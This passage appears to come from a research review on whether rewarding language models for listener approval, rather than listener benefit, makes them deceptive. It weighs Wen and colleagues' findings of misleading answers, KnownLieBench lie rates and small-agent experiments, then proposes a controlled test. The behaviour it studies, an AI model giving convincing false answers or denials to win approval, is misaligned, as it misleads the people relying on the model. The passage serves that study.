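Only two of these studies report training the same kind of model on rewards that differed in how well they matched the listener's interest. The conflicting reward made the models more misleading in Wen and colleagues' experiments but had no detectable effect on the lying rate in the KnownLieBench experiments. Wen and colleagues' results therefore show that conflicting reward can cause convincing wrong answers in their two tasks. It is also a plausible cause of false sales pitches and dishonest haggling, but testing this still requires a matching control.

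The argument for generalizing from small agents to language models is that training makes rewarded outputs more common in networks of any size. If misleading outputs bring more approval, they will tend to become more common too. Small agents also make it easier to rule out imitation. Blumenkamp and Prorok's robot had never read human text, so it can't have copied its false maps from people. *Four Bridges* speculates that human text teaches language models how deception works and that reinforcement learning may then encourage it where it is rewarded. *AI Deception* goes further and claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it.

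People who reason this way accept evidence about effects without requiring proof of intention, so they can compare a robot, a bargaining bot and a chatbot.

The small agents' varied behavior is evidence against the claim that such rewards inevitably produce deception. When both sides kept learning, many agents stopped communicating, withheld information or gave away too much. If language models behaved the same way, we would expect uninformative chatbots more than lying ones. The agent most similar to a language model is Blumenkamp and Prorok's robot, which also began with a cooperative code. But it trained with access to its teammates' networks, whereas a model trained on approval usually has to find a useful lie by trying it. The claim also fits poorly with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which knew the truth and had an incentive to deny it, yet almost never did.

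A skeptic can answer each demonstration of deception by asking for stricter evidence. Wen and colleagues discount experiments in which researchers induced misleading behavior through special prompts, training data or rewards, because the results may not carry over to ordinary training. KnownLieBench counts a false denial only if the model has already given the right answer. Wen and colleagues' own experiments did not induce misleading behavior in these ways, but they do not establish that the model had already given the right answer.

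An experiment that satisfied both sides would train one copy of a model on the listener's approval and another on whether the listener ended up better off. It would check what the model knew before each answer. Some listeners would later learn whether each answer was true and could adjust how much they trusted the model, while others would never find out. If lying increased only under the approval reward and only with listeners who never learned the truth, language models would be following the same pattern as the robots with frozen teammates.
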